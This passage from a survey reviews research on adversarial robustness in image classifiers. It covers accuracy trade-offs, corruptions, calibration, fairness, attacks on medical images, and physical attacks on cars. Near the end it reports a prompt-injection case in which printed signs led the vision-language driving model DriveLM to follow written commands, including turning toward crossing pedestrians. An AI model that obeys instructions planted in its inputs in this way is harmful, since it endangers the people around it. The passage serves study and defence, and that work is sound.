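At least part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from the training method. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) compares ways of training a small CIFAR-10 network. One method, ReBAT, gave 82.1% clean accuracy and 50.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Adding a stronger attack late in training reduced clean accuracy to 77.6% and raised robust accuracy only to 50.9%. The paper's own method reached 82.6% clean accuracy and 51.0% robust accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) credits extra unlabelled images with improving the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

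Showing the network more clean images during training has mixed effects. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains networks on a mixture of clean images and images perturbed by various amounts. Doubling the weight on clean images raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.1% to 92.8% and its accuracy under perturbations of size 8/255 from 43.5% to 44.9%. For a larger WideResNet, the same change raised clean accuracy from 94.2% to 94.6% but lowered accuracy at 8/255 from 48.3% to 46.6%.

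Robust models still lose accuracy on ordinary inputs, though less than they used to. *VanillaBench* averaged the clean accuracy of the robust models published each year. The highest yearly averages were 93.2% on CIFAR-10 (2023) and 77.4% on ImageNet (2024), at least 6 and 13 points below the best ordinary models. Of the 184 robust models with a matched ordinary baseline, only two were more accurate than the baseline, each by about 0.4 points.

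Most other defences also reduce clean accuracy. Purifiers and input transformations remove relevant detail along with the perturbation, and certified Lipschitz networks lose far more accuracy on ImageNet than adversarially trained ones. Defensive distillation hardly changed clean accuracy, but it gave little real robustness.

### Noise, blur and weather

The standard tests for everyday disturbances use corrupted copies of familiar test sets. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) describes CIFAR-10-C as the CIFAR-10 test images with 19 corruptions applied at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression. ImageNet-C does the same for ImageNet.

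An average over all these corruptions can hide large differences. Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training helps on average on CIFAR-10-C, although their three robust networks did much worse than an ordinary one in heavy fog. On ImageNet-C, the matched pairs of Hesse and colleagues show no average benefit. The ordinary networks kept 66% of their clean accuracy and the robust ones 62%. Multiplying these shares by the clean accuracies gives the proportion of corrupted images classified correctly, which is roughly 54% for the ordinary networks and 46% for the robust ones.

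Fog may be so harmful because it reduces contrast. Suppose an object is 0.10 brighter than its background, and fog replaces 70% of every pixel's brightness with the same grey. The difference shrinks to 0.03. An adversarially trained network has learned to keep its answer when pixels change by up to 8/255, or about 0.031, so it may ignore the faint outline that a person or an ordinary network would still use. Random noise instead adds faint pixel changes, which the network ought to ignore. The fog result fits this explanation but can't confirm it alone.

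*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes* reports that its training method outperformed other methods on CIFAR-10-C at every level of severity. All the networks compared were trained adversarially, so the comparison shows which robust network did best, but not whether robustness itself helped.

Across their 326 models, Hesse and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between adversarial robustness and robustness to corruption. In the same study, three modern training recipes that use no adversarial examples raised accuracy under attack from 12% of clean accuracy to between 32% and 47%, but reduced accuracy on corrupted images from 50% of clean accuracy to 6% or less. Such a large drop needs independent confirmation. If it is real, a network can become much harder to attack while becoming almost useless on blurred or noisy images.

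Larger models and better data can also make models more robust. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models on six kinds of visible change, including the ImageNet-C corruptions and pictures in different artistic styles. They measured how often a change caused an error on an image the model had originally classified correctly. In their fitted formulas, this rate falls by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. The first figure probably includes some of the effect of size, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on more carefully selected images and had an error rate of 10.3%, slightly lower than that of models trained on about 155 times as much data.

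Zimmerli and colleagues also fine-tuned ResNet-50 networks on images masked with semi-transparent coloured shapes. The networks then coped with new arrangements of the shapes but not with new colours. Six people who labelled masked images from ten classes were over 93% accurate at every level of opacity.

These studies do not test purifiers, distilled networks or certified networks on blur and fog. A purifier might well remove random noise, because its denoiser was trained to do that, but fog removes contrast, which the purifier would have to restore.

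### New data sources

A natural distribution shift occurs when the images a system receives differ from its training images because of something like a new camera or location, rather than artificial edits. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) measures how well models handle such shifts by their effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on the new images minus the accuracy predicted from its performance on the original test set. For example, if ordinary models with 65% accuracy on the original test set typically score 50% on the new images, a model with the same original accuracy that scores 56% on the new images has an effective robustness of 6 percentage points.

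Most of the methods in that study did not help networks classify neighbouring frames of a video consistently. Adversarial training was an exception, with an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video test and 4.9 on another. The differences between neighbouring frames are usually small, so they resemble the perturbations used in adversarial training more closely than the changes caused by a new camera or country would. However, effective robustness compares models of equal clean accuracy. Since adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, a robust network can have positive effective robustness and still make more errors on the video than its ordinary counterpart.

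Hesse and colleagues used larger shifts, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs repainted in other styles. On these images, the robust networks kept 63% of their clean accuracy and the ordinary ones 60%. The researchers count this as an improvement, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the loss of clean accuracy more than cancels it. Both kinds of network classified a little under half of the images correctly. Self-supervised pre-training, in which a network first learns from images without labels, helped much more when the researchers then trained the whole network on ImageNet. It raised the share of clean accuracy kept from 58% to 73%, and clean accuracy itself by 3 points.

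Adversarial training can also make a network depend more on misleading clues. Suppose 95% of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass. The colour of the grass is a large signal that a small perturbation cannot remove, whereas some details of the cow are faint. A network trained to ignore faint signals may rely more on the grass and then fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies training data with false associations of this strength. It reports that adversarial training can reduce accuracy when the association no longer holds, but that adversarial perturbations sometimes improve it.

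A purifier can add its own shift if its generative model was trained on other kinds of images, as in Du and colleagues' tests with a purifier trained on pictures of food.

### Confidence

Many systems use a network's confidence score to decide which cases a person should check. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, compared 71 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinarily trained networks of the same design. Even on clean images, the robust models were consistently less overconfident, meaning that their average confidence in their wrong answers was lower.

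Lower overconfidence does not guarantee better calibration, as two imaginary networks show.

| | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 87% |
| Average confidence when right | 99% | 75% |
| Average confidence when wrong | 90% | 50% |
| Average confidence overall | 98.6% | 71.8% |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 3.6 points too high | 15.3 points too low |

The robust network is much less confident when it is wrong, but its overall confidence is further from its accuracy. Grabinski and colleagues acknowledge that their robust models were not always better calibrated on clean data.

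The team's headline result is a large drop in average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images, from 0.67 for ordinary networks to 0.19 for robust ones. The 0.67 must measure something other than the average gap between confidence and accuracy, because an ordinary CIFAR-10 network is right about 95% of the time, so its confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most about 5 points on average. The explanation may be the exponent in the paper's formula. If the exponent is large, the result depends mainly on the worst-calibrated confidence level, even if very few images have that level of confidence.

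Hesse and colleagues did not find a similar improvement. In their matched ImageNet pairs, calibration error was slightly higher after adversarial training, but the evidence for this increase is weak. Across all 326 models, they found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration. The reduction in overconfidence is therefore better established than any general improvement in calibration.

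Referring doubtful cases depends most on whether wrong answers receive lower confidence than right ones. Grabinski and colleagues found that robust and ordinary networks did about equally well on this measure for clean images, corrupted images and images altered by the Square attack. The robust networks were clearly better only under PGD, the kind of attack most of them had trained against. On clean ImageNet photographs, the ordinary network's confidence separated right from wrong answers best, though the team had only a few ImageNet models. So a hospital or factory that expects no attacks would gain little from a robust network's confidence scores, and would need a new threshold for referring cases because the scores are lower overall.

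Two design changes seemed to help more. One adversarially trained network with a different method of shrinking its internal images, and another with an adjustable activation function, stayed confident in right answers and were less confident in wrong ones. The team had only one model with the adjustable activation function, so it is too early to generalise.

Defensive distillation makes referral harder because it produces large logits, which push probabilities towards 0 and 1. Suppose a system refers every image with a confidence below 90% to a person. If an ordinary network's logits for cat and dog differ by 1, its confidence in cat is 73%, so the system refers the image. If the logits are 100 times larger, the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1 and the system accepts the doubtful answer. A stricter threshold cannot help, because many doubtful and clear cases have the same score.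 Dividing the logits by the training temperature before computing the probabilities would restore the differences between the cases' scores.

Networks can also be underconfident, so people have to check many answers that were right. In *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025) search for inputs that reveal this underconfidence and add them to the training data. They propose combining these inputs with ordinary adversarial examples to correct both underconfidence and overconfidence.

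None of these studies tests the calibration of purifiers or certified networks. A smoothed classifier abstains when its votes are close, so those cases can be referred elsewhere. But the share of votes for an answer measures only how stable it is under noise, so a wrong answer can still receive most of the votes.

### Uneven losses

A loss of accuracy can be concentrated in a few classes. If nine of ten equally common classes lose 5 percentage points each and the tenth loses 35, the average loss is 8 points. A buyer who sees only the average won't know that the system has become unreliable for the tenth class.

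Adversarial training affects some groups of data more than others. According to *GF-Score* (2026), Benz and colleagues first documented this unevenness, and later work showed that it is systematic. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) describes the differences between groups as severe and says that they affect both accuracy and robustness.

Hesse and colleagues measured the balance between classes from the spread of their accuracies and average confidences. Adversarial training lowered this score from 0.80 to 0.78. They also found that less accurate models tend to be less balanced, so some of the imbalance may be related to the loss of accuracy. They caution that balance between ImageNet classes may not reflect fairness in the real world. Members of a group of people usually appear under many of a classifier's labels, so a network could be equally accurate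 for every class and still work poorly for one group.

The toy task of Tsipras and colleagues suggests why some classes might suffer more. A network that ignores faint details has little left to distinguish classes that differ only in those details, such as cats and dogs in tiny photographs, but it can still tell ships from horses by their large features. Researchers have not settled the cause, however. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) observes that the robust accuracies of different classes tend to form two clusters, one high and one low, and leaves the explanation to future work.

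One remedy is to give the weaker classes more weight in training. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) reports that this reduced overall performance in early experiments. CFA, one of the later methods designed to avoid that loss, uses separate training settings for each class. *Enhancing Robust Fairness* reports that it improved results for the worst class while maintaining average performance. These methods all require new training, so they do not help someone who has already bought a network. *GF-Score* provides a way to measure the differences between classes in a finished network without running attacks.

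Randomised smoothing can also harm some classes more than others, because the added noise can stop the classifier from predicting a class that occupies a narrow region of the input space. Purifiers may replace rare content with something more common. Reporting accuracy for each class would reveal part of this problem, but it could miss errors on rare cases within a common class.

### Fidelity

A faithful decision changes when the relevant content of an image changes, and only then. *Adversarial Examples are not Bugs, they are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives one argument that adversarial training improves fidelity. It attributes adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that people cannot understand and small changes to the image can alter. The weak features in the toy task are an example. They contain real information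 about the label, so using them raises clean accuracy, but a network that uses them can change its decision when a person sees no change in the image.

Adversarial training discourages the use of these features, which may make a network's decisions easier to understand. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradient to show which pixels most affected the result. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but followed edges and other visible parts of the object for adversarially trained ones. They then attacked the robust networks with a much larger perturbation budget than the one used in training, about eight times as large on CIFAR-10. The altered images often looked like real members of another class, whereas attacks on ordinary networks only made the images look noisy.

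The team judged these pictures by eye and called the experiments exploratory. A network can have legible gradients without being robust, as the failure of Ensemble Everything Everywhere showed. Legible gradients also don't show whether the network needs a feature it should ignore, because a clear outline of the background would look as meaningful as a clear outline of the object.

Hesse and colleagues tested both points more directly. They measured reliance on shape with pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Ordinary networks followed the shape in 29% of decisions and adversarially trained ones in 72%, which is closer to how people see. To measure attention to the object, they replaced its background with one from another class and recorded how much accuracy fell. Adversarial training made practically no difference to this drop.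 The shift towards shape is an advantage only if shape is relevant to the task, and for some tasks texture matters more.

Non-robust features can still be reliable in ordinary use. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature may be easy for an attacker to change and still survive blurring or a change of contrast. If so, removing it would reduce accuracy without any benefit where nobody attacks.

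Fidelity also requires that the decision change when the relevant content does. A network that fails to respond to such a change shows excessive invariance, an idea that Tramèr and colleagues credit to Jacobsen and colleagues. The original definition covered changes of any size that alter the true class but leave the output of one of the network's inner layers the same. Such invariance is common in ordinary networks, and there is evidence that robust networks have less of it in their logits. Tramèr and colleagues looked instead at the final label and at changes within the size limit set for an attacker, and found that defences make the problem worse.

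In the experiment, 40 people labelled handwritten digits, half of them unaltered and half altered to look like another digit. The table shows how often each network agreed with people on the images that people assigned to a new class. The first results column covers images with a limited number of altered pixels, about 26 on average.

| Network | Few pixels altered | L∞ change of 0.3 | L∞ change of 0.4 |
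|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Trained on L∞ PGD (0.3) | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Trained on L2 PGD (2) | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All four networks classified 99% of the unaltered digits correctly, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference between them. The fault also appeared on changes larger than the budget for which a network had been trained. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than the undefended one on changes of 0.3 or more, even though robustness to attack usually declines quickly outside the training budget.

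Tramèr and colleagues explain how a network can be this insensitive and still do well on test data. In a simplified version of their toy task, the true class depends on the sign of x₁, which is 0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, x₂, is 1 or −1 and is only weakly related to the true class in general. But the people who assembled the training data removed unusual cases, so x₂ matches the class in 99% of the remaining examples. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 0.99 cannot use x₁, because such a change can reverse its sign. It learns to use x₂ instead and reaches 99% accuracy on the test data, with or without an attack.

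If each feature decreases by 0.6, the first goes from 0.5 to −0.1, so the true class changes. The second, x₂, only goes from 1 to 0.4, so the network keeps the old label. The researchers suspect that MNIST contains features like x₂. For example, the number of bright pixels is probably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it predicts 8s fairly well in a dataset as tidy as MNIST.

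If the designer knows which features are irrelevant, varying them at random during training should stop the network from relying on them. Tramèr and colleagues tried this by rotating and shifting the digits before adding the perturbation. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained on large perturbations still did worse than the undefended network.

The same conflict can arise in photographs, because relevant and irrelevant changes can have the same norm. In one of the team's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple has the same L2 size as random noise that nobody would notice. A network that ignored every change of that size would still classify the image as a goldfinch. Under the L∞ norm, changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, and some researchers have tried to train networks to withstand 32/255. At that budget, a network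 with higher robust accuracy can be less faithful to what the image shows.

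## Medical diagnosis and driving

To exploit a vulnerable network, an attacker must get an altered input to it. A medical scan passes through several computers before software classifies it, so someone with access to one of them can change individual pixels. A car's camera takes its own pictures, so an attacker outside the car has to change the scene or the light that reaches the lens.

### Motives for altering a scan

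The people who submit a medical scan often have the best opportunity to alter it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argue that American healthcare also gives them a motive. Insurers pay doctors and hospitals according to the recorded diagnosis, and some providers already record more lucrative diagnoses than the facts support. The paper cites an estimate that medical fraud cost as much as $272 billion in 2011. It also describes a Florida dermatologist who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations.

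If insurers required a classifier to confirm that each operation is necessary, a dishonest dermatologist could add a perturbation to a photograph of a harmless mole so that the classifier reports a melanoma. A drug company could alter chest scans so that tumours seem to shrink during a trial. An insurer could alter photographs of mildly diseased eyes so that the classifier misses the disease and the insurer does not have to pay for surgery.

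Submitting a scan from another patient who has the disease would be simpler but easier to detect, because medical images are often as individual as fingerprints and an insurer could compare the scan with the patient's earlier ones. A small perturbation to the patient's own scan leaves the identifying features in place. The fraudster can also choose borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree, so a human reviewer would struggle to prove the diagnosis wrong.

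These scenarios are hypothetical and depend on insurers trusting a classifier's answer. If nobody checks the images, submitting a false bill is easier than creating an adversarial example.

### Three medical classifiers under attack

Finlayson and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks to recognise diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They attacked each one with 20 steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 0.02, and separately with an adversarial patch, a small pattern that covers part of the image. They built the black-box attacks on another network of the same design. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

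| Input | Eye photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control in which the team pasted in a piece of a real image that the network had assigned to the target class with high confidence. This did far less damage than the adversarial patch. Under white-box attack, the networks were also almost 100% confident in their wrong answers, so a rule that refers low-confidence cases to a doctor would not have caught these errors.

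The same adversarial patch works on any image. An ophthalmologist could stick one on the lens of the clinic's camera, and the patch would then already be in every photograph when it was taken. Later checks for tampering with the file would find nothing.

An attacker may not need medical data. Developers often start from a network trained on ordinary photographs, because medical images are scarce. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022) used ordinary photographs to compute universal perturbations, each of which works on many images. The perturbations fooled classifiers of skin lesions, chest X-rays and retinal scans.

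Some of these attacks change an image so much that a radiologist would probably notice. *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis* (2022) reviews earlier experiments, including one in which FGSM reduced a mammogram classifier's accuracy by up to 30%. In that experiment, the similarity between the original and altered images fell below 0.2 on a standard measure that gives identical images a score of 1.

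### Forged tumours

In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained generative networks to insert cancerous tissue into normal mammograms and to remove it from those of cancer patients. They showed the altered images to a diagnostic model and to five specialists in breast imaging.

On unaltered images, the model was only moderately accurate, correctly classifying 44 of 74 images with cancer and 319 of 364 without. Removing the cancer changed its answer on 42 of those 44 images, and inserting cancer changed it on 209 of the 319. In total, the alterations changed its answer on 251 of the 363 images it had classified correctly, or 69.1%.

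The specialists looked at 436 images, half of them forged, and judged whether each was real, without having to make a diagnosis. They then studied 100 pairs of real and forged images and repeated the test on a new set.

| Reader's experience | Forgeries spotted, before and after | Real images recognised, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29%, 30% | 94%, 85% |
| 13 years | 51%, 65% | 65%, 49% |
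| 12 years | 35%, 51% | 100%, 97% |
| 7 years | 71%, 70% | 94%, 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44%, 27% | 61%, 65% |

Studying the pairs helped two readers spot more forgeries, though one of them also rejected many more real images. The least experienced reader got worse at spotting forgeries. Years of practice did not predict who would do well.

Even the best reader would be of limited use for detecting forgeries, because they are presumably rare. That reader spotted 71% of forgeries before the training and rejected 6% of real images. If one mammogram in 1,000 were forged, the reader would spot 71 of the 100 forgeries in 100,000 mammograms but would also reject about 6,000 real images, so only about one rejected image in 85 would be a forgery.

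In most of these images the relevant content has changed, so they are not adversarial examples in the sense used so far. If someone inserts a convincing tumour, a classifier that works correctly should report cancer. Zhou and colleagues' figures are consistent with this. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.82 at separating real images with and without cancer, and 0.94 at separating forged ones. Adversarial training would therefore be the wrong remedy, because a network that kept its original answer after a tumour had appeared would also be dangerous with genuine images.

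Zhou and colleagues expect a radiologist to catch an ordinary perturbation more easily, because the picture will look healthy while the software reports cancer. That protection disappears if no doctor looks at the picture. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first system that diagnoses from images without a clinician interpreting them.

### Protecting scans without erasing small findings

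Finlayson and colleagues recommend protecting the file as well as the classifier. A scanner could compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a pixel, and store it as soon as it takes the image. An insurer could then check the submitted file against the stored hash. This does not reduce diagnostic accuracy, and it works equally well against perturbations and forged tumours, but not against a patch on the lens. They warn that adopting such a system across healthcare would be very hard because hospitals are slow to change their software.

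They also saw promise in preprocessing designed for a particular type of medical image. This was optimistic, because attackers who know about an input transformation can usually defeat it. In medicine, such preprocessing could also remove the finding itself, which may be faint and tiny.

Microcalcifications are small specks of calcium that can be an early sign of breast cancer. Zhou and colleagues' original mammograms had pixels 0.07 mm apart. After the team shrank the images for its high-resolution test, each pixel covered about 0.17 mm, so a speck of that width would occupy a single pixel. A filter that replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours would reduce the speck's contrast to a ninth, while the centre of a mass 8 mm wide would keep its full contrast.

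Average accuracy could hide this loss. The test set in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* has 1,440 breasts, 62 of them malignant, and the malignant cases include 26 microcalcifications. If a model found all 62 cancers and a filter then made it miss those 26, its overall accuracy would fall by only 1.8 percentage points, but it would miss 42% of the cancers.

Purifiers may also replace unusual details with typical healthy tissue, and measuring how often this happens would require a separate count for each type of finding. *Differences between human and machine perception* offers a suitable design. Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams, and each reader received every exam with a different amount of blur. The images have labels for masses, microcalcifications and other lesions. A hospital could run such a set through JPEG compression or a purifier and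 compare the number of cancers missed before and after for each type of lesion.

Robust training raises a similar problem because it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. Finlayson and colleagues call this an ethical dilemma, since protecting against fraud would cause more wrong diagnoses for honest patients.

### Attacks in front of the camera

Attackers may want to make a self-driving car crash, but they could also gain from making it stop or change its route. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives another vehicle and tries to lead the self-driving car along a route they choose. The car constantly makes new decisions, so fooling it in one camera frame achieves little. The paper therefore argues for judging attacks by where the car ends up after many rounds of perception and control.

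A physical attack such as a sticker can change part of an image completely but leaves the rest unchanged, whereas an attack with a small L∞ budget can change the whole image, but only slightly. Suppose a sticker covers 40 by 40 pixels of a 224 by 224 colour image, or about 3% of it. If it changes each of the 4,800 colour values there by 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has an L2 length of 35. The largest change allowed by an L∞ budget of 8/255 has an L2 length of only 12. Robustness to one kind of attack therefore does not imply robustness to the other.

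The attacker also has less control over a sticker than over a file. The pattern has to work after printing and at different distances, angles and light levels. Attackers usually optimise the average result over many simulated views, as they do against randomised defences.

In the best-known demonstration, Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign so that a classifier read it as a speed limit sign. They and other groups later attacked detectors, which have to find the sign in the picture before identifying it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign-recognition system in real driving.

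Some attacks need no printed pattern. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, review one in which a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign and a classifier read the sign as 80 km/h. In another, patches of reflective material look harmless by day and mislead the classifier only when a car's headlights shine on them.

### Tests on four commercial cars

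Most of this work used academic models, but in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published attacks on four car models from 2023 and 2024. They printed patterns meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs, drove past them on the roof of a car park, and recorded whether the car still displayed the sign to the driver.

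The researchers did not know the cars' software, so they computed each pattern on two public detectors and relied on the attack transferring to the cars. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which, with two detectors, gave ten combinations for each attack. They ran each combination three times, and the three results always matched.

| Attack | Transfer success reported for academic models | Combinations that worked on the cars |
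|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Only 2 of 30 combinations (6.67%) worked, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successes hid the stop sign from the same car. FTE failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success on a commercial vehicle and it had transferred best between academic models. Success on one car is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on another.

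Wang and colleagues found one possible reason in how the cars store detected signs. They showed three of the cars a sign for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove on. The cars still responded as if the sign were there, and cleared it from memory only after passing its position. The team calls this spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a lost object in memory for less than three seconds.

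To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it. To make the car register a sign that does not exist, one success is enough. Suppose the approach to a sign has n stages and the attack works at each stage with probability p, independently of the others. Then

- a hiding attack succeeds with probability pⁿ, and
- an appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

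With p = 0.5 and n = 5, these probabilities are 3.1% and 96.9%, whereas an average over camera frames would give 50% for both. The real gap is likely smaller because the stages are not independent: a pattern that works at 20 metres will often work at 15. But when Wang and colleagues rescored published attacks, some hiding attacks that had succeeded 50% to 90% of the time by the old measure scored 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

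Memorisation cannot explain every failed attack on the road. The only car that did not memorise signs resisted all six stop-sign patterns, while two of the patterns fooled a car that did. The first car's detector may have differed too much from the public ones. Wang and colleagues present memorisation as only one potential factor, and they could not look inside the cars to check.

The tests also took place only in sunshine at 5 mph, and the attackers had no access to the cars' networks. An attacker who bought the same model of car and tried many patterns on it might do much better. The result is therefore good evidence that published attacks rarely transfer to commercial cars, but much weaker evidence that the cars are robust.

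### Combining sensors

Many self-driving cars combine cameras with radar and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, distinguish two ways of combining sensors. In early fusion, the system merges the raw data or simple features before looking for objects. In late fusion, each sensor's software finds objects separately, and the system then matches the results. For example, it might treat a LiDAR box and a camera box as the same car if their overlap is more than half of the area they cover together.

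How much combining sensors helps depends on the rule for disagreements. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of hiding a pedestrian from the camera and, independently, a 10% chance of hiding the pedestrian from the LiDAR. The attack works 5% of the time if the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, and 55% of the time if it brakes only when both do. The figures are reversed for an attack that creates a phantom pedestrian with the same probabilities. As with memory over time, a rule that makes objects harder to hide makes phantoms easier to create.

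A well-designed attack can also make the sensors' data agree. A camera records an object's direction more precisely than its distance. Gupta and Passerone describe the frustum attack, in which the attacker adds false LiDAR points in the same direction as a real object but at a different distance. The points are consistent with the camera's picture, so the matching step accepts them. The attack's inventors tested it on five models that fuse camera and LiDAR data and three that use LiDAR alone.

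Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and found that few dealt with sensor fusion. They also simulated their own attack, which combined an infrared laser with false LiDAR signals to create phantom objects. A simulation cannot show how hard it would be to aim both at a moving car.

Sensor fusion helps least when only one sensor can capture the necessary information. LiDAR can detect a flat octagonal board beside the road, but reading the board depends largely on the camera. Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that 12 of the 13 car brands with sign recognition used any other sensor for it.

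### Stripes, checkerboards and false distances

A stereo camera estimates distance from two pictures taken side by side. For each point in the left picture, the software looks for the matching point in the right one. The sideways shift between them, called the disparity, is larger for closer objects:

distance = f · B / disparity,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the gap between the lenses. With f = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, a car 7 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels.

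Repeating patterns make the match ambiguous. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains that if a pattern repeats every s pixels, a match that is wrong by s pixels looks almost as good as the right one. If the back of the car in this example has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the software will also find good matches at disparities of 8 and 16 pixels, which correspond to 10.5 and 5.25 metres. If it chooses the 16-pixel match, the car seems 1.75 metres closer than it is.

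Ambiguity alone does not guarantee an error. *DepthVanish* tested a simple repeated patch at 7 metres, and the software still estimated 7.1 metres. The paper then optimised the intervals in the pattern.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, had much more success with simple repeating patterns that exploit the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate the two pictures. On one commercial camera, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was. The fault appeared in two standard matching algorithms, three deep networks and a system that combined stereo with LiDAR. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

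The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and the perception system judged part of the vehicle to be closer than it was. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that sudden braking endangers the traffic behind, and that the error can occur without an attacker because fences and other regular structures also have repeating patterns.

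Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose checking how similar the competing matches are and suppressing the distance estimate when it is ambiguous. They tested this defence in simulation and on a real vehicle, but the paper appeared only in September 2026, so others have had little time to attack the defence.

Stereo cameras can also be fooled without patterns. In *DoubleStar*, Zhou (2021) shone two lights at a drone by day and made it detect a nonexistent obstacle half a metre away. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), a scratched glass cover over one of the two lenses produced a false surface much closer to the camera. The other lens was clean, but this gave no protection because the camera calculates distance from both views. Two countermeasures that the paper tested still left roughly 30% to 45% of the attack's effect on estimated depth in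 daylight.

Newer driving systems that use vision-language models, which process both images and text, can also fail by following printed text as if it were a command. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports on experiments by Burbano and colleagues, who placed signs with printed instructions in view of the camera. The attack succeeded 81.8% of the time on a driving model called DriveLM. In one case the model followed a sign's instruction to turn left although people were crossing the road. On a small robotic vehicle, the signs worked more than 87% of the time. The signs are plainly visible and readable, so limits on perturbation size do not apply to this attack.

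### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Attacks that use mirrors, checkerboards and printed commands support a long-standing criticism of research on adversarial examples. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most papers on defences study "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. In the standard game, the attacker receives a randomly chosen image and may change it only imperceptibly. Real attackers often choose their own starting point and do not care whether the change is visible.

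Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a person who illegally streams a boxing match and wants to evade software that recognises copyrighted video. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will accept a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to start from cases like this and work out what the attacker can do. They also warn that research on classification errors may miss the main risk if the attacker has an easier route to the goal, as when someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign puts a bag over the sign.

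Apruzzese and colleagues (2022) used the slogan "Real attackers don't compute gradients." According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with industry and could not identify anyone who had used gradients to craft a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) explains why this is plausible for software that detects network intrusions. Outsiders cannot obtain its gradients or send it test queries, and blind changes to the traffic are far easier. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real attacks and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, which leaves the actual risk unclear.

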